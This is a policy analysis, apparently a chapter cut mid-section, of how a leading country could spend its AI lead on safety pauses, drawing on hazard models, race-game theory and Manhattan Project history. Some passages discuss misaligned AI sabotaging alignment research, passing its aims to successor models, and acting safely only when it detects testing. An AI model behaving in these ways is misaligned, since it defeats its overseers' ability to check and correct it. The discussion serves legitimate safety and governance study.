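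A leader could also adopt safer methods that need more resources, a burden often called an alignment tax. The AI Futures Project gives the example of algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. A company could also prevent its models from reasoning at length in ways people can't read, or have other AI systems monitor them constantly. None of this requires a scientific breakthrough. But these methods would still slow the leader after the pause ended, so its lead would keep shrinking unless its rival adopted them too.

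Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, agrees with Aschenbrenner that AI systems should do much of the research, since people working without them would need a very long delay if alignment turned out to be hard. He contrasts this with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's proposal to use a pause to make people more intelligent and have them solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade. No estimate of the American lead comes close to ten years, so a country relying on its lead alone would have to bet on automated research.

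That bet could fail if a misaligned system sabotaged the research or trained the next model to share its aims. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, which would delay when such sabotage became possible. The project would ideally exempt safety research, but then the newest and least understood model could be doing the work in which sabotage would cause the most harm.

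Outsiders would have to check that the time went into safety. This is hard because most AI research improves both safety and capability, and a company knows far more about its experiments than a regulator does. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies spend perhaps 25 percent of their compute on safety research and publish the results and nearly all the code. A company that secretly used this compute to improve its models would then be sharing the improvements with its competitors.

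However, a company that has to publish its findings may avoid testing its real production systems, which would make the research less useful. The group would therefore begin with about 5 percent and raise the share once the rules seemed to work. China could also read the published work. That would be good for everyone if it made Chinese systems safer, but any capability research published by mistake would shorten the American lead.

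Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Amodei bases his hopes for an extra year or two on how much researchers can learn from current models, but a government cannot work out from that how far the risk would fall in six months.

### A model of danger and knowledge

Even without that measurement, a model can show what the answer depends on. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which is mainly about competition between companies, divides the danger from AI into two parts.

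State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given ability in use. It builds up month by month, because a misaligned system gets more chances to do harm the longer it runs. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far ability advances, however long the advance takes. Safety knowledge reduces both:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

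Every 0.69 units of safety knowledge halves the hazard. An important assumption is that knowledge gained from one model also protects against every later model.

Slowing down without learning anything increases total risk in this model. The lab takes the same steps, so the total step hazard is unchanged, but it spends more months exposed to state hazard.

Gan adds up the hazard over the takeoff period to get a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11 percent. In Gan's main case, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, so H is about 1.39.

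Suppose the leader pauses at the very start of takeoff, continues safety research at its usual rate, and then develops AI along the same path as before. Each month of research multiplies all later hazard by e^(−0.086), or about 0.92. After twelve months, the later hazard is 0.36 times what it would have been:

1.39 × 0.36 ≈ 0.49, and 1 − e^(−0.49) ≈ 39 percent

The leader's existing system also poses some danger during the pause, but at the start of takeoff that danger is only about 0.002 a month, so it barely changes the results.

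| Length of pause at the start | Later hazard multiplied by | Chance of catastrophe, ignoring danger during the pause | Chance of catastrophe, including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 month | 0.92 | 72% | 72% |
| 2 months | 0.84 | 69% | 69% |
| 6 months | 0.60 | 56% | 57% |
| 12 months | 0.36 | 39% | 40% |
| 24 months | 0.13 | 16% | 18% |

The first year of pausing lowers the risk by 35 percentage points, and the second by another 22. The American lead might allow a pause of roughly two months after deductions, which would lower the risk by only six points.

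How much a pause reduces risk depends heavily on what the leader does with its chips. The table assumes the lab keeps 5 percent of its compute in safety research. If it also moved all its capability research compute into safety, it would learn a little over twice as fast, and a twelve-month pause would leave a 15 percent risk instead of 40 percent. If it used all its compute to serve customers, it would still learn something from watching its models in use, but the risk would be about 57 percent. The simplest pause the AI Futures Project describes has companies do exactly this, so it is the least useful kind for safety. The group sees it as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

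### Why the numbers are not evidence

Gan based the modeled lab's learning rate on a judgment, not an experiment. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project supposed that a full-speed takeoff would carry a 75 percent risk of AI takeover, and that strict risk limits could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan treated those limits as a twelve-month pause at the start and chose the learning rate that would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The 40 percent in the twelve-month row is therefore an assumption of the model rather than a finding. The other rows show what follows if one accepts that number and the rest of the model.

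The results depend heavily on Gan's guess about how productive safety research would be. With the full-speed risk held at 75 percent, a twelve-month pause would lower the risk to about 57 percent if research were half as productive as Gan assumes, and to about 17 percent if it were twice as productive. If research achieved nothing, the pause would raise the risk to 76 percent.

The starting risk is also in dispute. Gan's lower case uses 25 percent, the probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for extremely bad outcomes. If full speed carried a 25 percent risk and a year's pause cut the hazard in the same proportion as in the main case, the risk would fall to 10 percent. That 15-point reduction is less than half the reduction in the main case, although the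 leader would give up just as much of its lead.

I am more worried about the smoothness of the curve than about either figure. In the model, every month removes the same fraction of the remaining danger. But researchers might solve the easy problems within weeks and then make no progress for years, in which case a short pause would be worth more than the table suggests and a long one less. Or progress might depend on a discovery that they would almost certainly not make in two months.

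### Early or late

Aschenbrenner would save his six-month delay for the middle of the intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project also cares most about slowing down late, because the danger is greater then and the AI systems available to help with alignment are smarter. It says a permanent cap on research compute would add most of the extra time earlier, when systems are less capable. Another reason to save the lead is that a country can use those months only once. If it slows down a lot today and loses the lead, its caution will not matter much when another country or company builds the dangerous systems.

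In Gan's model, it is better to pause early, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later AI models and waiting is much safer while the current system is weak. In the main case, the hazard rate at full speed rises from about 0.005 a month at the start of takeoff to 1.2 a month at the end. A month at that final rate would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

If a lab begins a twelve-month pause when AI has covered half the range of ability between the start and end of takeoff, takeoff is already in month 15 of 18, because progress accelerates so sharply. A quarter of the total hazard, about 0.35, has already passed. The pause cuts the remaining 1.04 to 0.37, for a total of 0.72, which would mean a 51 percent chance of catastrophe. But the lab's existing system is now dangerous, and using it for another year adds about 0.40. That raises the chance of catastrophe to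 67 percent, compared with 40 percent for the same pause at the start.

In general, the value of a short delay is

hazard avoided per month = learning rate × hazard still ahead − hazard of waiting

The net benefit of pausing starts at 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.12. It falls throughout takeoff and becomes negative at month 15.9, after which Gan finds that pausing does more harm than good. A leader could delay that point by shutting down its most dangerous system during the pause, but it then couldn't study that system or use it for research.

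The same arithmetic applies to Aschenbrenner's plan. A six-month delay would leave a risk of about 57 percent if it came at the start of takeoff and about 70 percent if it came at the halfway point. For the later delay to do as well, safety research at that point would have to be about 2.4 times as productive as at the start. Gan assumes that AI already makes capability research about 3.2 times as fast by then, for the same compute. If it helped safety research equally, the later delay would be better. So the disagreement over timing depends largely on whether AI speeds up alignment research as much as capability research.

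The value of extra months also depends on whether lessons from weaker models still apply to stronger ones. Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 essentially because he thought they did not. Gan tests this by assuming that half of all safety knowledge becomes useless between the start and end of takeoff. The results below are for a twelve-month pause in which research compute moves into safety.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
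|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when later research is more productive and early knowledge fades, and even then it adds only three points. Losing half the knowledge does far more damage than choosing the wrong month.

The best time to start a pause also depends on its length. A full year of intensive safety research removes almost nine-tenths of the later hazard in this model, so better research could reduce it only slightly further. A pause of a month or two removes much less. If safety research became three times as productive over the course of takeoff, the best time to start such a short pause under Gan's formula would be somewhat later, even if no knowledge faded.

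None of these calculations models a rival. Gan represents China only as a limit on how late the leader may be. A late pause is also when a close follower would have the most to gain.

There are also practical reasons to begin early. The AI Futures Project warns that a government planning to wait might change its mind, or might not agree that the critical moment had come until AI had passed it. Starting with mild limits would set a precedent and teach officials how to enforce stricter ones. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly the time AI fully automates software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin today.

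A lab can lose some of the benefit of a pause by advancing too fast afterward. Its chips keep accumulating while research is stopped, so if it goes back to using the same share of them for research, it will advance faster than before. Gan's 15 percent figure assumes that the lab instead follows its original schedule a year late, which takes only an eighth of its chips rather than half because its compute has quadrupled. In a similar pause that starts in month 1.5, after which the lab goes back to using half its chips for research, the risk is 20 percent.

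### How much time different plans assume

People who plan for alignment work differ greatly in how many months they expect to have. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, arranges the possibilities by how much political will exists:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety | How they would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, through strong cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff |
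| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Alignment work, then a quick handover of the work to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Whatever the team can do with limited compute |

Only Plans B and C use a lead the way Aschenbrenner had in mind. Plan B needs about as much time as he wanted, but today's American lead would put the country in Plan C even if its government were as willing as Plan B requires. In Gan's main case, a pause of two to nine months at the start of takeoff would leave a risk of 69 to 48 percent, and a pause of one to three years would leave a risk of 40 to 8 percent. The comparison with Greenblatt's plans is rough, because they involve more than pausing and their extra months need not come at the start of takeoff.

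With less time, people have to trust AI systems with the research sooner. The abstract of Greenblatt's plans describes the handover in Plan C as possibly "janky", meaning that developers would hand the research to systems they had checked only hastily. A company with two months to spare might use that time mainly to decide whether its AI systems were trustworthy enough to continue the research alone.

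Plan C also depends on who is in charge. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which sets out a technical plan for this case, assumes that a responsible company is in the lead and that its managers will accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. The same lead would not improve safety if a reckless company held it.

A government could try to create more time by taking control of AI chips. The AI Futures Project gives an example from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario about superintelligence. In its slowdown ending, the United States intervenes in the supply of compute through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry. This would deal with rival companies at home but would not slow China directly.

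Carlsmith calls the unilateral use of a lead "burning a lead" and notes that the resulting delay can last only as long as the lead itself. He is hopeful about even a limited delay, because he expects the first few years of extra research to be the most valuable. But a few months is much less than a few years, and most of the safety gains he expects would require other countries to slow down too.

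### Knowing when to resume

A leader that stops has to decide at some point to start again, and no known test could show that its next system would be safe. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of safety if the model can detect that it is being tested. Developers also can't wait to see what happens after release, because the failure they fear might be irreversible. The leader could therefore use up its whole lead and end up with systems that look safer, without knowing whether they are.

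Extra months could help a company find alignment failures, which are easier to recognise than success. If the company catches its model trying to pass its own aims on to the next one, it knows that it should withdraw the model and find a remedy before continuing. Being unable to prove later that the remedy was complete would be a serious limitation, but the pause would still have been worthwhile because it revealed the problem.

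Carlsmith also thinks developers should meet a separate standard before each new level of capability, and that it is a mistake to imagine a single pause that ends when someone declares alignment solved. Developers would need to show only that the next step was safe enough, which is easier than showing that every future system will be safe enough.

He warns against setting that standard too high. While the world waits for safe superintelligence, other things could still destroy it, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war. He puts this background risk at roughly 0.1 percent a year, and people's average annual risk of dying at about 0.75 percent. If safe superintelligence would remove both, another year of delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today. He believes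 research could easily achieve that each year for at least a few years. But waiting for a formal proof of safety could extend the delay long after it had stopped helping.

Carlsmith's comparison requires someone to estimate how fast AI is getting safer, which is difficult but not impossible, unlike determining whether AI is safe. The AI Futures Project proposes giving several independent assessors the same access as a company's employees, averaging their estimates of the risk, and requiring the company to stay below a limit. It suggests a limit of around 1 percent a month per company, perhaps higher in the later stages. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

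The group acknowledges that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked, because nobody could prove that a judgment was biased. Existing reviews offer little to build on. METR, which evaluates AI models, has published a risk report on the leading companies, but it contains no numerical estimates of risk. Rules about how companies divide their compute would be easier to enforce, since inspectors can count chips, but they would provide no way to tell when the danger had fallen far enough.

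A national slowdown has one advantage over an international one at this stage. Assessors need to see a company's secrets to judge whether its next model is safe. A national regulator can see them without passing them to competitors, as regulators in other industries do. Carlsmith doubts that the United States would trust an international body with Chinese members to keep such secrets, so two governments that stopped together might be unable to agree on how to restart.

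If the lead is short, the rival's progress may force the leader to move ahead before its safety work is done. The AI Futures Project would have the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, whether or not its assessors were satisfied. Gan shows how easily time could run out. In the main case, without any safety knowledge, the final system of the takeoff period would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet the monthly safety limit, so researchers would need to halve the danger nearly six times. This would take at least 17 months with all the lab's compute and Gan's assumed learning rate. If the leader can finish a year late, it has 30 months in all, but it also has to develop the system in that time. If safety research is then less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule can meet both the safety limit and the deadline. That threshold rises to 86 percent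 if the leader can finish only two months late.

The leader would probably not know in advance which side of that line it was on. If the deadline came before it had met the limit, it would have to choose between going ahead with a system it knew was too dangerous and letting China go first. Carlsmith accepts that the standard might have to change as other projects catch up. That may be the best choice available by then, but the leader would be lowering its standard because of the race, which the lead was supposed to prevent.

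## What race models say a leader does with its margin

A lead lets a country be careful without losing the race, but the country may prefer to use the lead for something else. Several researchers have modelled this choice mathematically. Their models show when caution would be the leader's best move, but they can't predict what a president or a chief executive will do.

### A race in which safety costs speed

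*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.3, its AI has a 30 percent chance of working as intended and a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

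| Outcome | Value to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI is safe | 1 |
| Another team wins and its AI is safe | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

The letter e stands for enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Someone who thinks losing control of AI would be twice as bad as losing the race to China has an enmity of 0.5.

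Suppose everyone knows the teams' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a margin of Δ. The leader chooses a safety of s. The second team can still win, but only by making up the difference with fewer precautions, so its own safety would have to be slightly below s − Δ. It compares two values:

- winning with less safety: s − Δ
- losing to a safer leader: (1 − e) × s

It undercuts the leader if the first is larger, which happens when s is greater than Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, because a victory that ends in disaster is worth nothing. It therefore chooses

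s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety of 0.8, the second team could win with a safety just under 0.5. Winning would then be worth almost 0.5 to the second team and losing would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so it would cut its precautions and win. If the leader chose 0.6, winning and losing would both be worth 0.3 to the second team, so it would have no reason to undercut the leader.

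| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 85% |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% |

The lead is measured as a fraction of the time complete safety would take. If complete safety took two years, a lead of 0.3 would be about seven months, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of the American lead as measured by release dates.

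In the model, the leader's safety is proportional to its lead and inversely proportional to enmity. The paper assumes every team has the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the second team's. How careful the United States can be without losing the race therefore depends on how much China fears an American victory, and American hostility to China matters only if it increases that fear.

The formula also assumes that the follower takes no more risk than its own interests justify. If the follower in the example took no precautions at all, the leader could choose a safety level of only 0.3 instead of 0.6, because at any higher level it would lose the race to a team whose AI was certain to fail.

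A leader could lower enmity by promising to share what it wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the model. If the winner gives half its prize to causes that its rivals value as much as their own success, an enmity of 1 falls to an effective 0.5, and a leader with a margin of 0.3 doubles its safety to 0.6. The gain is smaller if the rivals value those causes less.

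In this model, the promise has to come while the teams are still deciding how much risk to take, earlier than Aschenbrenner would make his offer to China. The follower also has to believe it. Bova and colleagues note that a company with an enormous windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. A government with superintelligence would be even harder to hold to its word.

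### When winning by more is worth more

The leader in this model uses its whole margin for safety because winning by more would bring it no extra benefit. In reality, a larger lead might bring more profit, more military power or better terms in a negotiation.

Suppose the model is changed so that a safe victory is worth 1 plus 10 times the margin of victory. Suppose also that enmity is 1, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and the follower takes no precautions. If the leader uses its whole lead for safety, it has a 30 percent chance of a safe victory worth 1, for an expected value of 0.3. If it uses only 0.2, it wins by 0.1 and has a 20 percent chance of a safe victory worth 2, for an expected value of 0.4. The leader does better by keeping a third of its lead, although the chance of disaster rises from 70 to 80 percent.

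In this version, the leader holds back part of its lead only if winning by the full 0.3 would be worth more than twice as much as barely winning, so a modest commercial bonus for a bigger win would not change its choice.

Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" supports caution in one respect. If winning by any margin brings the whole prize, extra months of lead are useful only as insurance, and a leader who feared disaster should use them to improve safety. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War gives a leader a reason to keep its lead instead, because it suggests that a wider gap brings a more complete military victory.

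### What the teams know about each other

In the original model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The following figures come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with enmity set to 1 and each team's capability ranging from 0 to 2.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
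| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In these models, teams are generally less safe when they know each other's capability. A leader that learns its rival is close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. A leader that learns its rival is far behind can take more precautions, but only up to complete safety, so the gain in safety is smaller than the loss when the rival is close. But when enmity between teams is low and precautions slow development a lot, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

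More teams usually make the race more dangerous, partly because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. But if teams know only their own capabilities and precautions slow them only slightly, extra teams can reduce the danger. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

These results assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect the outcome. It calls a race decisive if a small advantage in performance almost guarantees victory. Under its formula, a score 0.3 higher than the rival's gives a 65 percent chance of winning when the decisiveness parameter is 2, and a 95 percent chance when it is 10.

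More decisive races, in which luck matters less, are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety greatly increases the chance of winning. Except in highly decisive races, it is safer for two states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, and this reduces the danger more than learning that they are close increases it.

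It is unclear whether better intelligence about China's progress would make the United States more careful. Learning that the gap was large would probably help. But if AI research consists of using known methods with more chips, the race may be highly decisive, and proof that China was close could make both countries take more risks.

### A follower with little to lose

In the original model, a larger lead always makes the leader safer, but this is less certain when the follower can build the same technology later and cause its own disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states use a dangerous technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses the technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of this work, a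 wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

A little experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end if the player won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

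Among 338 participants, those who were ahead tended to choose safe development more often than those who were behind. Participants were also more likely to make an unsafe choice just after their opponent had made one, which was the most consistent pattern in the data.

The finding about leads is fragile. The researchers had planned to test whether higher risk or a player's general attitude to risk affected the choices, and found no support for either. They decided to analyse the effect of being ahead only afterwards, and it was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would harm both sides.

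Among players who had just made a safe choice, those who were ahead were more likely to choose safely again. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose safely, though that difference may be noise. This is discouraging for anyone who plans to race first and be careful later. The winners had also made more unsafe choices on average than the losers, as one would expect in a game where unsafe development was faster.

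### Racing toward a rising safety threshold

The teams in the first model choose once and never see how the others respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, and a larger lead is more profitable. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in alignment research, rises at a steady rate slower than the firms' top speed. While the better firm's AI system is above the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China.

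In this model's cautious equilibrium, the follower always races. A leader slightly above the threshold may stop at once or race a bit further first, then wait until either the threshold or its rival reaches its level. Once the firms are level, both advance only as fast as the threshold rises. The leader therefore gives up its entire lead, unlike the leader in the first model, which still wins the race.

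Whether this happens depends on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. Two quantities set the boundaries:

- the extra profit growth that both firms enjoy if both race instead of keeping to the threshold
- the profit growth that one firm gives up if it slows down alone

The second boundary is larger because a firm that slows down alone loses its own progress while its rival keeps advancing. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety rises at half the firms' top speed. The first boundary is then 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, and the second is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

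| Danger above the threshold | What self-interested firms can end up doing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Race. They can't keep up a lasting joint slowdown |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either race or slow down together |
| Above 1 | Slow down together. Racing at full speed in all circumstances is no longer stable |

In the middle range, the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a leader that is exactly at the threshold and slightly ahead. If the follower will slow down once the two are level, the leader does best to let it catch up. If the follower will keep racing, a self-interested leader will race too, because its payoff is slightly higher from racing (0.3448) than from slowing down (0.3396).

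Faster safety research and greater patience both make a slowdown easier to sustain. If safety rose at 90 percent of top speed, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that kept to the threshold would give up much less growth.

The model also counts against a plan to sprint ahead and stop later. If AI is already far above the threshold, the leader races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and the existing system would remain dangerous throughout. A leader could therefore gain a large lead over its rival and no longer have an incentive to stop, even though this is when the world would most need it to stop.

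This result depends partly on the assumption that the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the leader does. A real leader could move its researchers and chips into safety work during a pause, which would shorten the wait. The firms in the model also care about disaster only because it would end their profits. Firms or governments that valued human lives as well would find it easier to slow down.

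*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that the danger comes only from developing stronger AI, so a firm that stops faces no further risk and keeps earning money from what it has built. Even then, if two firms trust each other moderately, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both stable outcomes. A leader's readiness to stop can therefore depend on trust even when stopping would make it completely safe.

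Secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain. In an extension of the threshold model, each firm's progress becomes visible only when it releases a product. If the delay is six months and safety rises at half the firms' top speed, a cheating firm can gain three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. At moderate levels of danger, the slowdown lasts only if the delay is short enough.

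Information about rivals is therefore harmful in one model and helpful in another. The teams in the first model use it only to decide how many precautions to cut. In the second, firms can respond to each other over time and can also use it to catch cheating, so outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes could help them keep to a slowdown.

### Whether a bigger disaster would deter anyone

More danger encourages caution in the threshold model, but not in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026). In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy an AI, the winner takes everything, and a disaster would ruin both. Each player expects the same harm from disaster whether it or its rival deploys the AI, so making the disaster worse does not persuade either player to wait.

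Tan infers that smaller disasters would not slow the race either, because they would leave the prize for winning intact. The proposed remedies are to share the prize or to make whoever deploys an unsafe AI liable for the harm.

The cost of disaster cancels only if waiting does nothing to reduce the risk. This is plausible when two rivals are level, since a player that waits lets the other deploy an equally dangerous AI. But a country with a real lead can make its AI safer and still deploy first. The cost then no longer cancels, and a worse disaster gives the country a stronger reason to use its time. Tan's argument explains well why close rivals don't stop, but it doesn't show that a country well ahead would behave the same way.

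### Rivals at home

The leader in these models decides for itself how fast to go, which a country with several competing companies can't easily do. In the safety formula, the leader's margin is its gap to the nearest rival, and an American company's nearest rival is usually another American company.

Suppose complete safety would delay a developer by two years, the United States is seven months ahead of China, and its best company is three weeks ahead of the next. As a fraction of those two years, the national lead is about 0.3 and the company's lead is about 0.03. With an enmity of 1, a united country would choose a safety level of 0.3 and the company would choose 0.03. Companies in the same country may mind losing to each other less than governments do, but the enmity between the company and its domestic rival would have to be only 0.1 for the company to be as careful as the united country.

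Gan estimates how much could be lost in this domestic race, using the same hazard equations used to calculate the value of a pause. In the model, three companies each choose how much compute to use to make AI more capable. A company that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a disaster at any company destroys the value of all three.

A company gains about 2.75 percent of its expected value from arriving a month earlier. Of that, 0.25 percentage points come from getting its money sooner and 2.5 from a better chance at the prize. The company counts only a third of the hazard its speed creates, because the other two companies bear the rest. So it will wait another month only if that reduces the total hazard by about 8.3 percent, which is three times 2.75 percent.

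If a common rule set one pace for all three companies, a reduction of only 0.25 percent would be enough to justify the same delay. One of the companies gets the prize whatever the pace, so the group gains only earlier income by hurrying.

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
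| One company slows to 0.06% and the others respond | 35% at the other two | About 20 months at the other two | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One company's restraint has only 27 percent of the effect it would have if it applied to all three companies. Its rivals slow down somewhat and finish takeoff about two months later than they would have in a full race.

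A country that relies on its lead could not stretch takeoff to 69 months, because it would fall more than four years behind schedule while China continued. The 12-month rule is a better guide to how long such a country could delay, though even that delay is longer than most estimates of the American lead. The rule would still cut the risk by 28 points, compared with 18 for one company that almost stopped.

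Requiring more safety research would not end the race. If every company had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent, the racing companies would put the rest into capability research, and the risk would be 54 percent. With the same safety spending and an unlimited common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4 percent.

The risk also rises with the number of companies, from 53 percent with two to 81 percent with four. Merging the leading companies into a national project, as Aschenbrenner expected, would end the domestic contest, but it would bring the dangers of secrecy and concentrated power that critics of a race describe.

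Another way to end the contest would be for every company to publish its discoveries immediately, so that none could get ahead. Gan finds that companies would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule. But foreign companies could read the discoveries too, so the country could lose the lead that was supposed to give its companies time to be cautious.

These percentages are illustrative. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, then adjusted the strength of the commercial contest until the model produced that figure. The model therefore can't show that the prize drives real companies. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but the benefit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

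The model also leaves out China. Each company picks one level of research for the whole of takeoff, so a company that gets ahead can't decide to slow down. The model also omits income from customers, which might persuade a company to use more of its chips to serve them. Despite these gaps, a common rule probably does have an advantage over one company's restraint, because a company that slows down bears the whole loss and gets only part of the benefit.

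### When a country would spend its lead on safety

A country would be most likely to use its lead for safety if its government first bound all the leading companies to the same pace. Otherwise the companies could race each other through takeoff, and the country could finish seven months ahead of China without having used any of those months for caution.

The government would also have to believe, as every leader in these models does, that its own AI could cause a disaster. It would have to value its lead less than the safety it could gain by using that lead up. This is more likely if winning narrowly would be nearly as good as winning by a wide margin, and if safety research is close enough behind that a pause the government could accept would make a real difference. If the country got its lead by rushing, safety research might be too far behind for such a pause to help, because the country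 would have pushed its AI further beyond what researchers knew how to control.

The United States could use more of its lead if China were willing to come second, or if there were good reason to think China would slow down after catching up. A credible offer to share the benefits would help make second place acceptable to China, and inspections would help the United States judge whether China would slow down. Without either, the United States would have to keep more of its lead in reserve in case China never slowed down.

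## What the United States did with its nuclear leads

The history of American nuclear weapons is the fullest record of what a government does with a technological lead. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and it stayed well ahead of the Soviet Union for about two decades after that.

A case is relevant here if the United States was ahead, someone in or close to the government proposed restraint, and restraint would have meant losing time or progress. Six cases between 1944 and 1969 fit, some loosely. The government pressed on in the first three and held back in the last three.

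### After the German threat disappeared

The Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, began as a race against Germany. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that German atomic bombs might fall on the United States and its allies the following year. Around that time, the German government was deciding that a bomb would take too long and cost too much.

British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the conclusion was probably right but would not rely on it until someone had accounted for every report that suggested otherwise. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers that followed the Allied armies across Europe, found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to build one in a reasonable time. Groves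 had little doubt left by the spring of 1945.

By then the American lead over Germany was as large as a lead can be, and the project was moving faster than ever. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left before Christmas 1944 because the reason for his work had gone. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, warns that the story of Rotblat's departure is more complicated than it is usually told. Few of Rotblat's colleagues could consider his reasons because, according to Makhijani, the project did not allow him to discuss them. Makhijani also reports that officials had apparently ruled out Germany as the first target as early as May 1943, without telling the scientists.

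The Manhattan Project is an imperfect test of what a leading country does with spare time, because the United States was still at war with Japan. Almost nobody in authority proposed slowing down, since the people in charge believed a delay would mean more months of fighting. But the project does show how easily work can continue after the rival that justified it is gone. Groves could always point to some remaining uncertainty about Germany, and by the time there was none, the government had other uses for the bomb.

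### The monopoly of 1945 to 1949

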